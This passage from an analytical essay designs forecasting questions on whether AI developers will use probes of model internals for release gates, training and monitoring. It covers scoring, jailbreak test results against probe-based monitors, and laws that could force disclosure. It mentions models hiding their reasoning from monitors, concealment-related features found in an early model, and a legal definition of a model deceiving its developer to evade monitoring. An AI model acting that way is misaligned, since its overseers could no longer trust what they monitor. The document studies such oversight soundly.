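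Judges also need to know which document to read. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework between May 2024 and April 2026, so judges would use the version in force on the release date. A company may have more than one framework. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic has added a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A gate in either document would count if the company had to pass it before release.

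The next table gives an illustrative forecast for one company.

| | Gate | No gate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human-preference training** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| **No human-preference training** | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| **Total** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the two practices were independent, the probability of both would be 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. This forecaster puts it at 0.4, which implies that a company is more likely to have a gate if it trains on human preferences (about 67%) than if it doesn't (25%).

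It would be easy to read this as evidence that the two are economic complements, meaning that each makes the other more worth having. But a cautious company might adopt both simply because it is cautious. Suppose it is equally likely that the company will be cautious or hasty by 2028, and that it then decides on each practice without regard to the other:

| | Chance of human-preference training | Chance of a gate | Chance of both |
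|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.765 |
| Hasty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.035 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The averages match the forecast exactly, even though neither practice makes the other more valuable in this scenario. A change in one practice that had nothing to do with caution would give better evidence of complementarity. For example, if a new law made gates compulsory and companies then invested more in human-preference training than they had planned, complementarity would be a more plausible explanation.

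The outcomes are still informative. "Both" would fit the objection, in which one system uses two methods. "Training alone" would mean that developers still don't rely on model internals when deciding on releases. "Gate alone" would look most like a shift from one family of methods to the other, but judges would have to check whether models had just replaced human raters.

### Scoring the four outcomes

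The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, works for any number of outcomes. For four, it is

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{4} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to outcome $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 for the outcome that happens and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0, and the worst possible forecast scores 2.

Suppose that the company trains on human preferences and has no gate. The illustrative forecast gave that outcome 0.2, so its score is

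$$(0.4-0)^2 + (0.2-1)^2 + (0.1-0)^2 + (0.3-0)^2 = 0.90$$

The next table compares this forecast with two simpler ones. The second column has the same totals (0.6 and 0.5) but is calculated as if the practices were unrelated. In the third, every outcome has a probability of 0.25.

| What happens | Joint forecast | Practices unrelated | Equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
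| Human-preference training alone | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Gate alone | 1.10 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

In the worked case, the joint forecast scores worse than a forecast made with no knowledge. It can still be a good forecast, because outcomes with a 20% chance happen fairly often. If its probabilities are right, its score will average 0.70 over many such questions, compared with 0.74 for the forecast that ignores the link between the practices. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting probabilities they don't believe.

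An edge of 0.04 is far too small to detect with only three companies. The companies also watch and copy one another, so their results provide less evidence than three independent tests would. A tournament would need many more companies or several years of answers to show who forecasts this subject well.

### Findings that change a release

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, will the company, or a named person with direct knowledge, publicly say that a finding from a model's internals delayed or changed a release?

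A release counts as changed if the company postpones it, restricts who can use the model, retrains the model first, or withdraws it. The finding must be a stated reason for the change, but not necessarily the only one. Judges should also record whether the model's behaviour or text had already revealed the same problem, since the finding might then have made little difference.

A recent case shows how a careless judge could go wrong. At the end of November 2026, HuffPost Greece reported in *Anthropic*, under a headline about a delayed release, that Anthropic had postponed its next generation of models by at least six weeks. Anthropic had in fact moved the start of pre-training from November to January. Amodei called the decision precautionary and said that no safety incident or well-founded concern had prompted it. Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights better and improve its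 alignment standards. This case would resolve "no" because there was no finding and no finished model to release.

The other case, Claude Mythos Preview, also resolves "no". Auditors found that features related to concealment were active in early versions, and Anthropic did restrict access to the model, but for a different reason. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, public access would have given attackers previously unknown flaws in essentially all the world's software.

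The case of the faulty training examples behind Claude Opus 4.6's Russian answers comes closer to counting. It would count if Anthropic had said that it postponed the release to remove those examples.

Companies decide what to announce, so the question also accepts signed accounts by current or former staff. Such accounts are a realistic possibility. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned in October 2026. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes him as saying that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". Anonymous leaks don't count, because nobody could check whether the source had seen the evidence.

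Securities filings may help a little. Anthropic has filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for a share offering, and CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* reports that almost a third of the registration document concerns the risks of the company's models. But such filings tend to describe what might go wrong, not why a company held back a particular model.

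A "yes" would be strong evidence that the company had come to rely on internals-based tools. If it then retrained the model and released it, the case would also support economic complementarity, because the finding would have been much less valuable without a way to act on it. A "no" would be weak evidence, since it could mean that the tools found nothing important, that behavioural tests found the problem first, or that the company didn't disclose the finding.

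### Training on a score from the internals

> Did the company use a score derived from a model's internals to train the flagship it was selling on 31 December 2028?

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* lists the ways researchers have used probes in training. They have added a probe's score to the training loss to reduce toxicity, and used it as a reward or penalty to reduce sycophancy, deception and hallucinations. They have also used a probe to choose which of two answers to label as preferred. All of these count, but the last is easy to overlook because the training run itself can be ordinary DPO. The dataset records which answer was preferred, but may not show that a probe was used to choose it.

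Reward models cause more trouble because, as a commenter on Nanda's post noted, one with a linear output layer resembles a probe. It scores an answer as

$$r(x,y) = w^{\top} h_n + b$$

where $h_n$ is the activation at the last token, $w$ a list of learned weights and $b$ a constant. Kramár and colleagues' linear probe has almost the same form, except that it averages over all the tokens. A question that counted every linear score computed from activations would therefore count nearly every model trained with RLHF, and the answer would be worthless.

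When developers train a reward model, they normally change the network beneath the output layer too, so that its activations come to represent how good an answer is. A probe instead computes its score from activations the network already produces. The question therefore counts a score only if the developer fitted it without changing the underlying network, and only if that network is the flagship or an earlier version of it.

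Under this rule, a company that used Goodfire's hallucination method on its flagship model would get a "yes", because those probes read a frozen copy of the original model. So would a company that froze a copy of its flagship and trained only a new output layer to predict human preferences, because that layer is a probe, even if the company might call it just a simple reward model.

An audit that leads a person to remove bad training data doesn't count, because no score enters the training. Steering a model while it trains doesn't count either. The answer can therefore be "no" even if the company used the model's internals in training.

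Silence is especially hard to interpret here, because a company that trains on a controversial signal has more reason not to mention it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.1 chance to "yes", 0.3 to an explicit "no" and 0.6 to "undisclosed". Among companies that disclose the answer, a quarter would be using the method, but the share could easily be higher among those that don't. "Undisclosed" therefore has to be a separate answer and can't count as "no".

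An explicit "no" would mean that the company had kept the division of labour that the objection depends on. A "yes" would mean that this division had ended at the company, because its internals-based tools would be helping to shape the model. But it wouldn't show that those tools were replacing preference training. When Fel and colleagues added an internal penalty to DPO, the penalty made the preference data more useful. Judges should therefore note whether the company reduced its preference training for the same behaviour.

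### What a probe adds to a text monitor

> In tests published in 2027 or 2028, by how many percentage points does adding a probe to the text monitor raise the share of failures the company's system catches, if the system flags 0.1% of harmless traffic either way?

If $R(0.1\%)$ is the share of failures a system catches at that rate of false alarms, the answer is

$$G = R_{\text{both}}(0.1\%) - R_{\text{text}}(0.1\%)$$

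Fixing the false-alarm rate matters because any monitor catches more failures if it raises more alarms. Suppose a text monitor catches 90% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Adding a probe raises the catch rate to 94% but also doubles the false-alarm rate to 0.2%. If the text monitor alone would have caught 93% with its threshold lowered to allow 0.2%, the probe accounts for only 1 of the 4 extra percentage points.

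Cunningham and colleagues have published something close to the right test. They set their probe, their text classifiers and various combinations to each flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, then ran them on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to jailbreak a model. The probe combined with a small text classifier let the fewest attacks through. The probe's scores also agreed less with the text classifier's than those of two text classifiers did with each other, which helps to explain why adding the probe caught extra attacks.

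That test still wouldn't qualify, because the researchers chose each detector's weight using the same attacks on which they reported the result. This probably didn't inflate the result much, since equal weights did nearly as well, but a forecasting question should require the weights to be chosen on separate data.

The figures from live traffic would fail for a different reason. The final system, which uses probes, flagged 0.050% of production traffic, compared with 0.036% for the earlier text-only cascade. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the system with probes and five in 569,000 attempts on the text-only cascade. The lower rate could come partly from flagging more traffic, and one more weakness found in the system with probes would have made its rate the higher of the two.

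Kramár and colleagues' results can't be used to answer the question either, because they chose each detector's threshold to minimise a weighted mixture of errors, so the false-alarm rates differ. But they set the thresholds on data from different sources than the test data, with no prompts in common, and this question should require the same separation.

The question also requires a test on at least 100,000 harmless exchanges, to narrow the uncertainty in the false alarm rate. If a test finds ten false alarms in 10,000 harmless exchanges, the measured rate is 0.1%, but the true rate could be from about 0.05% to 0.18%. With 100 false alarms in 100,000, the range narrows to about 0.08% to 0.12%.

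Outside evaluators can supply the result only if they can test the system that customers will use. A result for safeguards that a company later replaced doesn't count. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a general jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version.

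If $G$ is close to zero, the probe may still save computing, but it catches little or nothing that the text monitor misses. A positive $G$ shows that the probe is useful, but not that the two methods are complements. Suppose the text monitor alone catches 90% of failures, the probe alone 85%, and the two together 94%. The probe adds 85 percentage points when there is no text monitor but only 4 when there is one, so by this measure they are strong substitutes. The published test therefore has to include the percentage of failures that the probe catches alone.

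The developer cannot tell from these numbers whether probes and preference training are complements. To find out, they would have to repeat the whole test on a version of the model from before its safety training.

### How much traffic probes screen

> Of the tokens that the company monitors in December 2028, what share will probes screen: less than 25%, 25–50%, 50–75%, more than 75%, or undisclosed?

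The question counts tokens rather than exchanges because an exchange could be one short query or an agent's work for a whole day. Judges score customers' traffic and the company's internal traffic separately because a single figure for OpenAI, for example, would not show that its frontier training runs don't use the probes.

A probe counts as screening traffic only if its result can block something or trigger another check. In December 2025, Anthropic ran a probe on every exchange in a trial on production traffic, and about 5.5% of exchanges were passed to the text classifier. The system took no action on its results, so the share of that traffic screened by a probe would have been zero, rising to 100% on the day Anthropic let the same system act.

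The share can also change when probes screen the same amount of traffic as before. Suppose that probes screen 60 of every 100 monitored tokens. If the company stops monitoring 20 of the other 40, the share rises to 75%. Companies therefore need to publish the total number of monitored tokens as well. If a company has changed what it monitors and publishes only a percentage, judges should treat the share as undisclosed.

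A high share would show that probes had become routine, but not whether they had replaced text monitors or were feeding them. In Anthropic's trial the probe did both, because the text classifier read only the exchanges that the probe passed on. It also helps to know what share of traffic the text monitors read. If that share falls as the probes' share rises, with the total unchanged, the company is replacing some text monitoring with probes. If both shares rise, the two methods may be complements, or the company may just have become more careful. Neither result would be evidence about preference training.

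### If written reasoning becomes harder to monitor

> (a) If the company's flagship at the end of 2027 has lower chain-of-thought monitorability than its flagship at the end of 2026, will the company extend probes during 2028 to a kind of traffic they didn't screen before?
>
> (b) If monitorability hasn't fallen, will the company extend probes in this way during 2028?

The company's own tests determine whether the condition is met, as long as it runs the same versions on both models. If the tests disagree, the majority result counts, and a tie voids both forecasts. Extending probes to frontier training runs would be a clear "yes" for OpenAI, while replacing one probe with a better one on the same traffic would be a "no".

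The question needs a definition of "monitorability", because this condition concerns only the chain of thought. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses the word to mean that a new linear probe can still detect a property after training. A model could keep that kind of monitorability while its written reasoning became useless to a monitor.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.7 chance of wider probe use if monitorability falls and 0.5 if it doesn't, and thinks there is a 0.6 chance that it will fall. The overall chance of wider use is then

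$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.62$$

Monitorability will either fall or not, so only one of the two conditional forecasts will be scored and the other will be void. McCaslin and colleagues used pairs like this to measure how informative a question is, and here the main interest is in the difference between the two forecasts.

A gap of 20 points suggests that the forecaster sees probes as a substitute for reading the model's reasoning, to be used more as the reasoning becomes less reliable. If the forecaster instead gave 0.5 after a fall and 0.7 otherwise, the two methods would look more like complements. A forecaster could reasonably hold that view, since OpenAI uses a reviewer that reads text to find what its probes miss, and OpenAI might trust the probes less if it could no longer check them this way.

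Greater model capability could also explain the gap. A more capable model may be better at hiding its reasoning, and its developer may extend every kind of monitoring because the model is more dangerous. Forecasters can partly test for this by answering the same pair of questions about monitors that read only the model's actions. If those forecasts also differ by 20 points, general caution is a better explanation than a switch from reading text to reading activations.

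### Laws and audits that could supply evidence

Developers control most of the evidence for all six questions, so it matters whether any law will require them to make some of it public. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced models. Only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden.

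The Illinois law, SB 315, is the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Its main duties apply to developers with more than \$500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, they must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model.

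This could make a release gate much easier to verify. If a company's framework says a model must pass a test of its internals, the auditor has to report whether the company substantially complied. Breaking its own framework could cost the company up to \$1 million the first time and \$3 million for each later violation, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to leave such a gate out. The Act doesn't mention preference training, probes or any other method, so a company with no gate could pass its audit without revealing anything about its training or testing methods.

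From 2028, the Act requires a company to hire an auditor every year, but it sets no deadline for finishing the audit. Once the company receives the report, it has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The results of an audit that begins in December 2028 might not appear until well into 2029, so the six questions accept evidence until the end of June. The company can black out trade secrets and details whose disclosure would weaken its cybersecurity. It must normally explain the kind of redaction and the reason for it, but it would want to hide information such as a probe's design and catch rate.

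The Act's other records are less useful:

- Large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, but they can do this in a system card, so forecasters may learn nothing extra.
- From 2027, they must file a disclosure statement, which covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and nothing about safety methods.
- They must report critical incidents within 72 hours. These include a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring outside a test, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the first anonymous summary is due by 1 January 2029.

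The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. That should make what companies do publish slightly more trustworthy.

European rules may produce more detail but less public information. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU AI Act. According to BCLP, a law firm, companies that sign it give the EU's AI Office a report on each model's systemic risks and safeguards before they put the model on the market. That report could well describe a probe or an audit of the model's internals, but it goes to a regulator. *AI Act Documents*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists another commitment, to keep documentation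 up to date and give relevant parts of it to companies that build on the model. Forecasters can use these documents for the six questions only if somebody publishes them.

Congress could change the American sources before 2028. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would stop states from newly requiring AI developers to undergo outside audits, report incidents or disclose risks, the duties most likely to yield evidence. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors has since outlined a version in which stronger state laws would remain in force, though the full text wasn't public by the end of November. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a Utah legislator at a December panel objected to a provision that would override state laws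 for three years. Democrats will control both houses from January, but what they will do about AI is unclear, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Courts could also intervene, since the Justice Department has a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The six questions can therefore be resolved using any published report that a law requires, whether or not SB 315 survives. The Illinois law would let a company comply through an equivalent federal law, but only if the federal law also required independent audits.

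Voluntary reviews are a weaker substitute. The White House accord that the large developers signed in September 2026 includes external audits, but CBS News describes it as a non-binding pledge under which a committee of each company's board oversees the reports. An outside reviewer may also agree with a company's conclusion without accepting its methods. According to thezvi's summary, METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk report but affirmed that the risk was low. An assessor's general approval therefore can't settle the question about what a probe adds to a text monitor, which requires the catch rates and false-alarm rates.
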